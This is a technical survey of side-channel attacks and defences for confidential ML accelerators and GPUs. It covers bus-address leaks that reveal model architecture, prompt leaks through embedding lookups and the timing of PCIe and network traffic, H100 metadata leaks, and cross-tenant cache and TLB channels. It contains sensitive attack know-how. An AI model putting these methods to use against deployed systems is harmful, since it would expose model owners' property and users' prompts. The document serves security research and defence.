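An ordinary memory chip stores what it receives and returns it on request. The accelerator must send it each address and each read or write command in a form the chip understands. An observer on the bus therefore sees the address, type and time of every request, according to *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025).

Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, describe the usual way to encrypt a neural accelerator's memory. As with AES-GCM on the PCIe link, the chip combines plaintext with a pseudo-random pad, but here the pad depends on where the block is stored:

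C = P ⊕ AES_K(PA ‖ VN)

PA is the block's physical address, and VN is a version number that increases with every write. The same data therefore have different ciphertext at another address or after another write. Each block also has an authentication code, and many designs add a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes whose root stays on the chip, to catch replayed blocks. The accelerator still sends the address itself over the bus unencrypted.

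Much of the research on these designs concerns their overhead, because fetching codes, version numbers and tree nodes adds memory traffic. MGX, like TNPU, saves some of this traffic by generating version numbers on the chip, which is possible because a neural network writes its data in a predictable order. That predictability also makes the addresses easier to interpret. Xuan and colleagues derive several pads from a single AES engine and adapt the size of the blocks they authenticate. In simulations of server and edge chips, their design ran 12.3% faster than earlier ones and was 87.6% more energy-efficient.

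### From traffic volumes to layer shapes

A neural network is a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the numbers learned in training, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. At two bytes per weight, they occupy

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes, or about 33.6 MB.

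If the accelerator fetches 64 bytes at a time, an observer sees 524,288 reads from one region of memory each time the layer runs. The accelerator never writes to that region while answering prompts, but it does write activations and then read them back as input to the next layer. This read-after-write order shows where one layer ends and the next begins. In a network with branches, it also shows which layer feeds which.

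The 33.6 MB alone do not determine the layer's shape, since a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix is just as large. The activations can settle the question. Suppose the accelerator processes B tokens at once, and each has n_in inputs and n_out outputs of two bytes. The observer can measure three volumes:

- input read: I = 2 × B × n_in
- weights read: W = 2 × n_in × n_out
- output written: O = 2 × B × n_out

Combining them eliminates B and n_out:

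n_in = √(I × W ÷ 2O)

With 512 tokens, the square matrix has about 4.2 MB each of input and output, which gives n_in = 4,096. The 2,048 by 8,192 matrix would have four times as much output as input.

In real measurements, caches hide some accesses from the observer, because data found in the cache never cross the memory bus. Wang and Oswald list a 50 MB second-level cache for the H100, which could hold this whole matrix. But a model with eight billion two-byte weights takes up 16 GB, so the chip has to fetch most weights again on every pass. Activations are smaller and may stay in the cache, in which case the observer might be unable to measure I and O.

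The observer learns the model's architecture, which is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect, but none of these volumes reveals a weight's value. An accelerator that treats every value alike would read the same addresses in the same order even if all 16.8 million weights were zero. Lee and colleagues note that the architecture is often a developer's core intellectual property. Knowing it also helps an attacker build a substitute model on which to prepare further attacks.

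### Attacks that recovered network structure

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) attacked convolutional networks running on a custom accelerator whose external memory held encrypted data. These networks recognise images by sliding small filters across them. Commercial GPUs had no confidential mode at the time. As Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) summarise the method in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, the attacker finds the layer boundaries from read-after-write order and estimates the size of each layer's data. The attacker then uses equations to find the filter shapes consistent with those sizes, and rules out any that would need much more or less arithmetic than the layer's running time suggests.

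For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, this left 24 possible structures. Its second layer shows why several candidates remained. One has 256 filters of 5 by 5, followed by a step that shrinks the output to 13 by 13. Another has 64 filters of 10 by 10 and a 26 by 26 output that is not shrunk. Both have 614,400 weights and produce 43,264 values. They need about 448 million and 415 million multiplications respectively, so running time hardly distinguishes them either.

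An attacker can train all 24 combinations and keep the most accurate. When Hua and colleagues trained them, accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. For a second network, SqueezeNet, 329 combinations remained, or nine if the attacker assumed that its repeated modules all had the same shape.

They also found one case in which addresses leak information about weights. Many networks replace negative outputs with zero, and some accelerators save bandwidth by not writing those zeros to memory, so the number of writes depends on the values. For an output max(0, wx + b) with a positive weight w, the accelerator writes the output only when the input x is above −b/w. Someone who can choose the inputs and count the writes can therefore learn the ratio of b to w. The leak disappears if the accelerator writes the zeros too.

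A GPU is a harder target than a custom chip. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* that a GPU may run one convolution as ten or more separate programs, called kernels, and that its software chooses among seven convolution algorithms. Caches also filter the memory traffic. When the researchers classified each kernel by its own running time and traffic, they got about 30% wrong.

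The final version of their work, *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), borrows from speech recognition. A listener can often guess a misheard word from the rest of the sentence, and layers also tend to follow one another in familiar orders. The researchers generated 8,500 random networks, trained a sequence model on 80% of them and tested it on well-known networks. They measured error as the number of layer insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers.

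| Network | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Traffic volumes and timing | 1.7% |
| AlexNet | Traffic volumes and timing | 2.0% |
| ResNet34 | Volumes, timing and addresses | 4.0% |
| ResNet101 | Volumes, timing and addresses | 6.7% |
| ResNet152 | Volumes, timing and addresses | 6.8% |
| NASNet (large) | Volumes, timing and addresses | 14.4% |

Hu and colleagues used an NVIDIA K40, which has external GDDR5 memory and no confidential mode. They took the traffic volumes from the GPU's performance counters rather than from a physical probe, so the results show what an attacker could infer from good measurements but little about how hard those measurements are to obtain. An H100 in confidential mode disables the counters.

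DeepSniffer recovered only approximate layer dimensions, but they were accurate enough for a further attack. The researchers used them to build substitutes for a ResNet18 classifier, then used the substitutes to craft images with tiny changes intended to make the original give a chosen wrong answer. This worked 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for substitutes from the same network family and 14.6% to 25.5% for substitutes from unrelated families.

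Later research has extended these attacks to other chips and software. HuffDuff, summarised in *NeuroPlug* (2024), targets accelerators that skip zeros. It uses timing and the fact that a filter needs fewer multiplications at the edge of an image. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) covers chips that pass data directly between their processing units. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024) recovers the layer sequences of both convolutional and recurrent networks from GPU traces, even after a compiler has merged and rearranged the layers.

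Mohammadi and colleagues still list threats to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as a direction for future research. A transformer repeats nearly the same block many times, which should make its structure easier to recognise. An open-weight model's structure is already public, so the memory addresses matter mainly if they reveal something about the prompt.

### When addresses depend on the prompt

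An ordinary dense layer reads all its weights for every input, but other parts of a model read only what a particular input requires.

The clearest case is the embedding table, which a language model uses to turn each token into a list of numbers. The table has one row per token in the vocabulary, so the address of a row depends directly on the token's number t:

address = start of table + t × row size

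If each row of the embedding table holds 4,096 two-byte values, a row is 8,192 bytes long, so the row for token 1,000 starts 8,192,000 bytes into the table. An observer who knows the vocabulary and the table's location can work out the prompt from the addresses alone, provided the lookups reach memory whose addresses the observer can see. Recommendation systems use similar tables for products or videos, where the addresses would show which items a person had viewed.

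Accelerators that exploit sparse activations, in which many values are zero, can also leak the input. If the chip skips fetching weights that would be multiplied by zero, the gaps in its reads show which activations were zero. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that predicted a network's classification from the timing of skipped multiplications, not from addresses.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of their sub-networks, called experts. If a layer picks two experts out of eight, there are 28 possible pairs, so the choice carries at most log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits of information. Over 32 such layers the limit is about 154 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only about 17 bits. An attacker would learn less than this limit, because the choices in different layers are not independent and several tokens may take the same route. Batching reduces the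 leak further, because when hundreds of tokens go through together, the accelerator reads nearly every expert and the observer mostly learns how the work was divided among the experts.

Even a dense model's memory accesses reveal the length of a conversation, because for each new token the model rereads stored data about every earlier token. A model with 32 layers that stores two lists of 4,096 two-byte values per layer keeps 524,288 bytes for each token. After 1,000 tokens, it reads about 524 MB of this data at every step.

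### Memory inside the package

The main argument that confidential GPUs avoid these leaks is that attackers cannot reach the memory bus. A layer of silicon inside the package connects HBM to the compute chip, so there is no exposed wire to probe. (Engineers also call this layer an interposer, but it is unrelated to the devices that attackers insert into memory sockets.) Lee and colleagues report that HBM is therefore as trusted as on-chip memory in some GPU threat models.

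Ordinary bus snooping is difficult on an H100 because the HBM is inside the GPU package. An attacker would have to open the package to repeat the Hua or DeepSniffer attack with a bus probe. But the H100 relies heavily on the package for protection because it leaves HBM unencrypted, so anyone who reached the wiring would get the data along with the addresses.

Accelerators with external memory have no such barrier. An extreme example is UPMEM's hardware, which puts small processors inside DDR4 memory modules. Ghoflsaz Ghinani, Zhang and Sadredini (2025), in *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures*, treat these modules as untrusted and split each secret number into two random-looking shares, one for the protected processor and one for the module. On real UPMEM hardware, this took about 4% longer to run than an unprotected version. Secret sharing hides the numbers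 but does not by itself hide which addresses the program uses.

| Where the accelerator's memory is | Example | What a bus probe can see |
|---|---|---|
| HBM inside the package | H100 | Nothing without opening the package |
| GDDR chips on the board | K40 | Addresses, request types and times; also the data if unencrypted |
| DDR modules | UPMEM | Addresses, request types and times; also the data if unencrypted |
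| Memory shared with the processor | Integrated GPUs from Intel, Arm and Qualcomm | GPU requests mixed with the processor's own |

On-package memory protects only the data that fit in it. The H100 in Wang and Oswald's comparison has 80 GB. If a service keeps a large embedding table or part of a model in the CPU's memory, some lookups go over the external DDR bus, where the CPU's encryption hides the data but not the addresses. Grace Hopper systems make it easier to keep data there, since their GPUs can use the CPU's memory directly over NVLink-C2C.

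Software on the CPU is another source of leaks. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites 2020 work by Hunt and colleagues showing that attackers could recover sensitive results from a GPU TEE by observing the host CPU, even with the GPU's memory isolated. The driver runs on the CPU, where it allocates GPU memory and launches each piece of work, so its behaviour reflects what the GPU is doing. The package also doesn't prevent leaks through caches that several programs share.

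### Oblivious memory

If the addresses were encrypted with a fixed secret code, an observer could still tell when a program returned to the same location and count its requests. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel On ML Inference Accelerators* examines how the amount of traffic leaks information from accelerators that encrypt both data and addresses.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) moves data after every access, so that two requests for the same item look unrelated. Path ORAM, a widely used version, arranges memory as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for a fixed number of encrypted blocks, and dummy blocks fill the empty places. A private table, the position map, assigns every real block to a random leaf. The block must lie somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf, or in a small private store called the stash. An access has four steps:

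1. The controller looks up the block's leaf in the position map.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to that leaf and picks out the block it needs.
3. It assigns the block to a new random leaf and puts it in the stash.
4. It re-encrypts the path and writes it back, along with any blocks from the stash that now belong there.

For each request, whether a read or a write, the observer sees the controller read and rewrite one random path. The next request for the same block follows an independently chosen path.

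The cost grows with log N because each level of the tree has twice as many buckets as the one above, while a path uses only one bucket per level. A tree with N leaves has log₂ N + 1 levels. For N = 2²⁴ blocks, one leaf per block and four blocks per bucket, each access reads

4 × (24 + 1) = 100 blocks

from 25 buckets, and then writes 100 back. Doubling the amount of data adds just four blocks to each read. But the starting cost is high. If the 33.6 MB weight matrix were in an ORAM of its own, in 64-byte blocks, each access would read 80 blocks, and one pass through the matrix would read about 2.7 GB and write as much again. Hu and colleagues give a lower figure for ORAM, up to ten times the normal bandwidth, and consider even that impractical for GPUs.

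The position map can also leak information. For 2²⁴ blocks, it needs 24 bits per entry, or about 50 MB in total. If the controller keeps the map in ordinary memory, its lookups reveal what the tree was supposed to hide. Designs that run on a CPU TEE must therefore make the controller's own accesses oblivious too. Guo and colleagues found that oblivious key-value stores, which look up data by name instead of address, can take more than 2,000 times as long as ordinary ones to answer queries.

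Their alternative, BOLT, uses HBM as the private memory. It stores the position map, the stash and some of the data there, and keeps the rest of the data in encrypted pages in the host's memory. BOLT assigns each item two random bins and stores it in one of them. For every request, it accesses both bins, draws two new random bins and puts the item in whichever is less full. This keeps the bins evenly filled, so the pages can be small. The extra bandwidth grows with log₂ log₂ N, which is about 4.6 for N = 2²⁴ items, compared with 24 for log₂ N. Earlier designs could not do this because they assumed a small, fixed-size private memory, whereas BOLT's grows with the data.

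Guo and colleagues built BOLT on a Xilinx U55C, a reprogrammable accelerator card with HBM. BOLT was up to 279 times as fast as existing oblivious stores, including one from Facebook, at loading data and up to 480 times as fast at answering queries. The prototype did not use a GPU or NVIDIA's confidential mode, and the design assumes that the card is attested and isolated.

BOLT would suit an embedding table, where the secret is which row the model reads, and its designers suggest that a confidential GPU could use it to fetch data. It is less suited to hiding a dense layer's shape, because an oblivious store still reveals the number of requests. Disguising the layers may add less overhead. *Neural ORAM*, a defence against Hua and colleagues' attack, reports a very low memory overhead that does not increase with the number of layers. Random dummy traffic seems to help less. In the DeepSniffer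 experiments, distorting the measurements by up to 30% only raised the average error from 8% to 16%. Hu and colleagues suggest faking read-after-write links instead.

BOLT's guarantee also depends on the package keeping attackers from observing the HBM. An attacker who could observe it would see which position-map entry the card read for each request, and could again tell when two requests were for the same item.

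## Timing and metadata on the link between processor and accelerator

The H100's package encloses the wires to its memory, but the PCIe link to the processor runs outside the package, and the host controls it. Gu and colleagues cite the Hermes attack of 2021, which reconstructed neural networks just by snooping on PCIe traffic, before GPUs had a confidential mode. AES-GCM encryption now prevents this, but the host can still see the size and timing of each transfer and any control data that the driver leaves unencrypted.

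Researchers have confirmed on an H100 that some control data are readable. The evidence that timing on this link can expose a user's data comes from older GPUs without a confidential mode.

### Six data paths on the H100

Gu and colleagues used a server with two 84-core AMD EPYC 9634 processors, SEV-SNP enabled, and eight H100 SXM5 GPUs. With confidential mode on, they passed a single GPU through to a CVM with 64 GB of memory. They tested two such CVMs, one with driver 550.54.15 and CUDA 12.4, the other with driver 570.86.15 and CUDA 12.8. They added logging to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver and read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would.

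They found six paths between the CVM and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can observe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Management commands and replies | Queue pointers, message headers and a table of addresses | Confirmed leak |
| Memory transfers with the system processor | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | How long a transfer takes | Potential leak |
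| Memory faults | Encrypted fault reports | A pointer that advances with each report | Confirmed, low risk |
| Unified memory | Page copies and page-table updates | Set-up commands, queue pointers and completion signals | Confirmed leak |
| Memory wiping | Commands that clear freed memory | The commands and their completion signals | Confirmed leak |
| CUDA | Prompts, weights, GPU programs and launch settings | Unknown, apart from the size and timing of transfers | Unsettled |

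"Confirmed" means the researchers found control data that the host can read. They did not recover any prompts or weights through any of the six paths.

#### Management commands

The driver puts each management command in a queue in shared memory. The GPU's system processor carries out the command and puts the reply in a second queue. Gu and colleagues logged this exchange and decoded the log using the definitions of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit. The host cannot decode the commands this way because the driver encrypts their contents.

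The headers are unencrypted, though, and so is a table with the addresses of all 129 memory pages involved: the table itself, two queue headers and 126 queue slots. The table's first entry is its own address, which makes it easy to recognise in a copy of the server's memory. The host can then follow the queue pointers to the active message and read its header, including the element count, which can reveal the type of command. Gu and colleagues say this inference works "with high accuracy", but they give no figure.

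These commands initialise the GPU and manage its resources. Their pattern probably reveals more about which software is running than about what a user typed. The host can also change the pointers, which could make the GPU repeat or skip commands. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well as the contents.

#### Transfers that take longer when they are large

Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the system processor over the lifetime of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of the request exceeded the time needed to move the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

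The request stating the transfer size is encrypted, but the host can watch the queues and time the gap between request and reply. If the timings for large and small transfers never overlapped, the host would learn which kind each transfer was, at most one bit per transfer. Gu and colleagues showed the timing difference but did not use it to infer a secret. Prompts and weights normally go through the copy engines instead, so this channel mainly concerns the driver's own data.

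#### Faults and readable registers

A GPU program that uses an invalid memory address triggers a fault. The system processor encrypts a report of the fault, places it in shared memory and advances a pointer, which the host can read in one of the GPU's registers. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. The low risk is less certain for programs that use unified memory, where a fault can also mean that the GPU needs a page from the processor's memory. The pointer could then help the host track page movements.

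The fault pointer is one of the few readable registers with a known purpose. Gu and colleagues treat the 1,042 non-zero fields from their register scan as a concern, not a proven leak. The scan does not show whether any of the values change with the tenant's workload. Repeating the scan while different models run would help answer that.

#### Unprotected completion signals

Unified memory gives a program one set of addresses for both the processor's and the GPU's memory, and the driver moves pages between them. In confidential mode, the driver first has the GPU's security processor set up 16 pairs of protected channels. It then sends its page operations through these channels, which keep their queues inside the CPR and encrypt their commands.

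The set-up channel has weaker protection. The driver signs its commands, so the GPU can detect changes, but the host can read them. The channel's queue, pointer and semaphores are neither signed nor encrypted. A *semaphore* here is a number in memory that the GPU updates when it finishes a job, so the driver knows it can continue.

Memory wiping has the same weakness. When a tenant frees a large area of GPU memory, the driver splits it into chunks and signs a clearing command for each one. The security processor updates a semaphore after every chunk. The host can read the commands and count the updates, so it can probably estimate how much memory the tenant has freed.

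The cause lies partly in the hardware. The security processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it cannot send an encrypted completion signal. Newer drivers create a key for encrypting the wiping commands but don't use it. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA may intend to use it later.

Encrypting a semaphore hides its value but not its timing. The host can still detect when the ciphertext changes and infer roughly when the GPU finished.

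#### The closed CUDA path

Researchers know least about the path that matters most to users, which runs through CUDA. CUDA handles the tenant's data, the GPU programs that process it, and the settings for launching them. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA's driver uses, but they could not follow the closed code that prepares and submits the work. They describe their account of how CUDA should protect each item as speculation. The lack of a reported leak on this path is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

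Asad and Grunseid report that in their B200 tests with confidential mode on, every GPU kernel launch crosses an encrypted channel to the system processor and incurs a fixed overhead. Gu and colleagues suggest that on the H100, launches may go through the security processor or one of the protected channels. In both accounts, a message has to cross the link before the work starts. Neither group's experiments show whether the host can pick out these messages and match each launch with its completion.

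### How kernel timing revealed the content of images

A host that can time individual kernels might learn something about the data they process. Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Telekine* before any commercial GPU had a confidential mode. They used AMD GPUs without a TEE and assumed that a future TEE would hide the data but not kernel completion times.

The attack targeted ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Each layer corresponds roughly to one kernel, so the completion times show how long each layer took. An attacker who has the same model but not the victim's training data can run other images through it, record the times and train a second model to predict an image's category from the times alone.

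| Possible categories | Accuracy from kernel times | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |
| 30 | More than 6% | 3.3% |

The attack got its information from the times of the individual layers, since the total running time was hardly more useful than guessing. Hunt and colleagues think the leak occurs because some operations, probably multiplications by zero, take a different amount of time. When they set every weight in the network to zero, the attack's accuracy dropped almost to chance.

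Services often process inputs in batches. This helps the attacker when the inputs are alike, but hides most of the signal when they are mixed, as they would usually be in a service with many unrelated users. In batches of 32 images, the attack identified the main category 65.4% of the time when all the images came from one of four categories, compared with 42% for single images. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when four fifths of the batch came from the main category, and to 29.3% when only a quarter did.

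These figures probably don't apply directly to an H100. Hunt and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs. For convenience, they also took the completion times from a function in the GPU's software library. On a confidential system, that function would run inside the CVM, so a host would have to infer the times from encrypted traffic. It would also have fewer events to time when programs submit many kernels at once.

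Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment on a commercial confidential GPU. A convincing replication would use an H100 or Blackwell GPU with confidential mode on and take every measurement from the host.

### Signals specific to language models

A language model stores data about earlier tokens in its *key-value cache*. If this cache and the model's weights don't all fit in GPU memory, the software moves some of this data over the PCIe link to the processor's memory and back.

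Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, studied this traffic on an H100 with confidential mode on. They wanted to make the GPU faster by encrypting data before it asked for them, so they had to predict the next transfer. Three regularities made this possible:

- Moves of weights or cache were usually larger than 128 KB, while other transfers were usually smaller than 8 KB.
- Weights and cache came in different sizes, which anyone who knows the model can calculate in advance.
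- Weights returned in the same order on every pass through the model. Caches returned either in the order in which they had left or in the reverse order, depending on the software.

*PipeLLM* is a performance study and does not test an attack. Its predictor runs inside the CVM, where it has access to the address and length of every copy. But the host can observe the sizes and order of the copies, so it could probably use some of the same regularities. Tan and colleagues say that their system does not protect against side channels and that it introduces new ones.

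When the software moves a conversation's cache out of the GPU, the host could estimate the conversation's length by counting the pieces of data that cross the link. The model from the previous section stores 524,288 bytes for each token, so the cache of a 1,000-token conversation is about 524 MB. Asad and Grunseid's B200 sent bulk data in pieces of about 517 KB, so the host would see roughly one piece per token. The estimate would be less exact if the software allocated the cache in blocks of several tokens or moved several conversations at once.

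Swapping also reveals how busy the service is. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-30B, a 60 GB model, on their 80 GB H100, and it rarely swapped until the request rate rose. A larger model such as OPT-66B, which needs about 132 GB, may swap all the time because part of it has to stay in the processor's memory. Each full round of weight transfers then corresponds to one pass through the model, so the host could count the passes.

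Another tenant may also be able to exploit page movements. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack between partitions of a GH200 that estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

The host can learn less from a model that fits in GPU memory. The GPU still copies a small amount of data back at each generation step, as Yin and Wang saw on their B300, and the interval between copies depends on how much work the GPU does between them. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the GPU reads about 16 GB of weights per step, which takes roughly 5.3 milliseconds at 3 terabytes per second, a little below an H100's peak. Reading the cache of a 1,000-token conversation adds about 0.17 milliseconds, or 3%. The host might detect a difference of that size over many steps, but if conversations were batched, it would learn only their combined length.

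Speculative decoding may produce a stronger signal. In this technique, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable text comes out faster. According to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), Carlini and Nasr showed that someone watching the network could use these variations in speed to infer properties of a prompt. The host of a confidential GPU should be able to time the same steps on the PCIe link, without the irregular delays of the internet. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) says that researchers have not yet systematically studied leaks from speculative decoding or cache access inside TEEs.

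The user's connection to the service leaks similar information, and a TEE does not hide it. Many services send an answer over TLS a few tokens at a time, so the size and timing of the packets depend on the text. Anyone who can observe the network traffic, such as an internet provider, can record these patterns without access to the server. McDonald and Bar Or recorded such traffic from 28 commercial language models, none of which they tested as part of a TEE. They asked about the legality of money laundering in 100 different phrasings, mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. They projected that, with one such conversation among 10,000 others, the classifier would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models. These projections come from a controlled test, and real traffic is more varied.

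### Padding, fixed schedules and noise

Encrypting the remaining headers and pointers would close the plaintext leaks that Gu and colleagues found, but it would not change the size or timing of any message.

#### Fixed-size messages

The sender can pad short messages and split long ones, so that every message on the link has the same length. Padding a 64-byte transfer to 4,096 bytes multiplies its traffic by

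4,096 ÷ 64 = 64.

Padding a 512-byte copy to 4,096 bytes multiplies its size by 8, but this adds little traffic for a language model. At 100 generation steps per second, padding one such copy per step adds about 0.36 MB per second, while Yin and Wang's B300 could copy 11.3 GB per second to the GPU in confidential mode. Padding would also remove the timing difference that Gu and colleagues measured, because every transfer would take as long as the largest one.

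Padding doesn't hide the number of messages. The 524 MB cache from the earlier example would fill 128,000 messages of 4,096 bytes, and the host could count them.

#### Fixed-rate schedules

A fixed-rate schedule also hides how many real messages are sent. The sender transmits at set times whether or not it has anything to send, and fills empty slots with dummy messages that look the same as real ones once encrypted.

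Hunt and colleagues built their defence, also called Telekine, on this principle. They moved the application and the GPU's software library to the user's own computer, which left only the GPU and an untrusted relay program in the cloud. Telekine reduces everything the application asks of the GPU to kernel launches and memory copies, and handles them in four steps:

1. It pads each launch command to 320 bytes and splits or pads copies into 1 MB blocks.
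2. It sends launches and copies on separate fixed schedules. When training image classifiers, it sent 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and one block in each direction every 30 milliseconds.
3. If no real command is waiting, it sends a launch that does nothing or a block of dummy data.
4. It collects results at the scheduled times too. Each result carries a tag that shows whether it is ready, and if it isn't, Telekine copies the block again in the next slot.

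The host sees the same sequence whatever the image contains, so it can no longer time individual layers. It can still measure the total running time unless the user also disguises that. It can also distinguish broad types of application that use different schedules.

Hunt and colleagues require a GPU that hides when kernels finish, accepts launches that do nothing, and takes commands from its queue at a steady pace even while it is busy. They also disable unified memory, because it lets the host follow the GPU's memory accesses. Their prototype ran on two AMD Radeon RX Vega 64 cards and only emulated the overhead of a TEE. Gu and colleagues found encrypted completion signals on the H100 but do not describe any sent on a fixed schedule.

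Telekine slowed the training of three image classifiers by 10% to 22% over a simulated long-distance connection. Most of the slowdown came from controlling the GPU remotely and encrypting the commands. The fixed schedule added only three to six percentage points. The delay was much worse for single images, with ResNet50's response time rising from 20 to 273 milliseconds. For batches of 256 images, it rose from 988 to 1,195 milliseconds, or 21%.

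Chatbots may be closer to the single-image case, because they generate tokens in many short steps. Suppose a step takes 12 milliseconds, the next step needs its result, and the schedule has a slot every 10 milliseconds. Each result then waits for the slot at 20 milliseconds, which reduces the speed from 83 steps per second to 50. Shorter gaps between slots would reduce the wait but require more dummy messages.

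Swapping is the hardest traffic to hide this way because it comes in bursts. At Telekine's rate of 1 MB every 30 milliseconds, moving the 524 MB cache would take almost 16 seconds. A schedule fast enough for such bursts would have to run at that higher rate all the time. Tan and colleagues found that the processor's encryption speed limited encrypted copies to their H100 to about 5.8 GB per second. Some of the processor's cores would therefore be encrypting dummy data whenever the GPU had nothing to swap. Giving each model enough GPU memory to avoid swapping would be simpler.

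#### Random noise

Gu and colleagues suggest adding random delays as an alternative to making every command take the same time. Random delays add less overhead than a fixed schedule, but an attacker who can repeat the measurement can average out the noise.

Suppose an operation takes 10 microseconds longer for one secret than for another, and the defence adds random delays with a standard deviation σ of 100 microseconds. A single measurement reveals almost nothing. The average of n independent measurements, however, has a standard error of only

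σ ÷ √n.

After 100 measurements the standard error is 10 microseconds, as large as the difference. After 2,500 it is 2 microseconds, and the attacker can tell the two secrets apart with high confidence. The defence also adds a constant average delay, which the attacker can measure and subtract. Doubling the noise means the attacker needs four times as many measurements, but it also doubles the tenant's delays.

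Averaging works only if the same secret affects many measurements, so it suits attacks on an encryption key that the software uses thousands of times. Noise better protects a prompt that a user sends only once, although the host can still time hundreds of related steps in a long answer.

McDonald and Bar Or tested how well modest disguise works in practice on user connections. They scored their classifiers on a scale where 100% means perfectly separating the target topic from everything else.

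| Defence | Service tested | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding of random length | GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets at random times | GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake packets also doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. OpenAI and Microsoft have added random padding to their services, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. But their classifiers kept improving with more training data, so a defence that works against today's attackers may fail against one with much more recorded traffic.

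## Leaks between tenants through shared caches and memory controllers

The host controls the PCIe link, so it can time the traffic on it. Another tenant can't do this, but it can time its own work. Two workloads that use the same part of a machine slow each other down, which is called contention. A tenant whose memory reads slow down can infer that a neighbour is busy, and the pattern of slow reads may reveal what the neighbour is doing.

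A shared cache consists of sets, each with room for a fixed number of entries. An attacker can fill a set with its own data, wait, and then read the data back. A slow read means another program has pushed an entry out. The same method works on a *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB), which caches recent translations from the virtual addresses that programs use to physical addresses in memory. A memory controller can serve only a limited number of requests at once, so an attacker's reads also take longer when another tenant's requests are waiting.

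Two cooperating parties can use contention as a covert channel and make the signal as strong as possible. A victim usually produces a much weaker signal because it isn't cooperating, so a fast covert channel doesn't prove that ordinary workloads leak much.

### One GPU divided among tenants

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides a data-centre GPU into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own compute units, memory controllers and section of the L2 cache, the last cache before the GPU's memory. Tenants who need only part of a GPU can share one, supposedly without affecting each other.

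#### The undivided translation buffer

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) published the first attack on MIG in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*. They first worked out the structure of the TLBs in six GPUs by loading a translation into a TLB, changing the original in memory and checking which version the GPU used. If it used the old version, the TLB still held the entry. They found that MIG doesn't divide the last-level TLB on the A30 and A100, so all instances share it.

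In one covert channel, a sender in one GPU instance evicted address translations that a receiver in another instance needed. The receiver's reads took less than 850 clock cycles when a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) held the translation, and usually more than 1,250 when none did. On an A30 in the laboratory, the channel carried 31.47 kilobits per second with an average error rate of 0.21%. It was almost as fast on an A100 rented from a commercial cloud, and it still reached 25.42 kilobits per second while the sender's instance was also training an image classifier. Neither GPU has a confidential mode.

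At that laboratory speed, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8 milliseconds to send, and the 16 GB of weights in an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 47 days.

An ordinary victim leaks much less through this TLB. The TLBs one level up cover 64 GB of memory, more than any instance had, so most programs rarely need the shared one. In a preliminary test, the researchers could still tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using. According to an NVIDIA document cited in *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), Hopper GPUs mitigate the TLB leak.

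#### Attacks on GPUs that tenants use in turns

Without MIG, programs normally take turns on a GPU, and one program's data can remain in the L2 cache when the next program starts. *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) exploited this on the RTX 3060, 3080 and 4060, which are consumer GPUs without a confidential mode. The attack needs no timer, which helps because a GPU's varying clock speed makes timing unreliable.

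The attack relies on an instruction that deletes an entry from the L2 cache without saving it to memory. The attacker writes a new value to an address, lets the victim run, deletes the entry and reads the address. If the read returns the new value, the victim must have pushed the entry out earlier, because the GPU saves a changed entry to memory when it makes room for another. If it returns the old value, the entry stayed in the cache until the attacker deleted it.

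Zhang, Cai and colleagues used this method to identify which of 50 websites a user was visiting, with average accuracy between 98.4% and 99.0% depending on the GPU. They also identified letters typed on an on-screen keyboard, with accuracy between 67.7% and 98.1%. The attacker had to run a program on the victim's computer, but restricting access to precise timers, a common defence against cache attacks, would not have helped.

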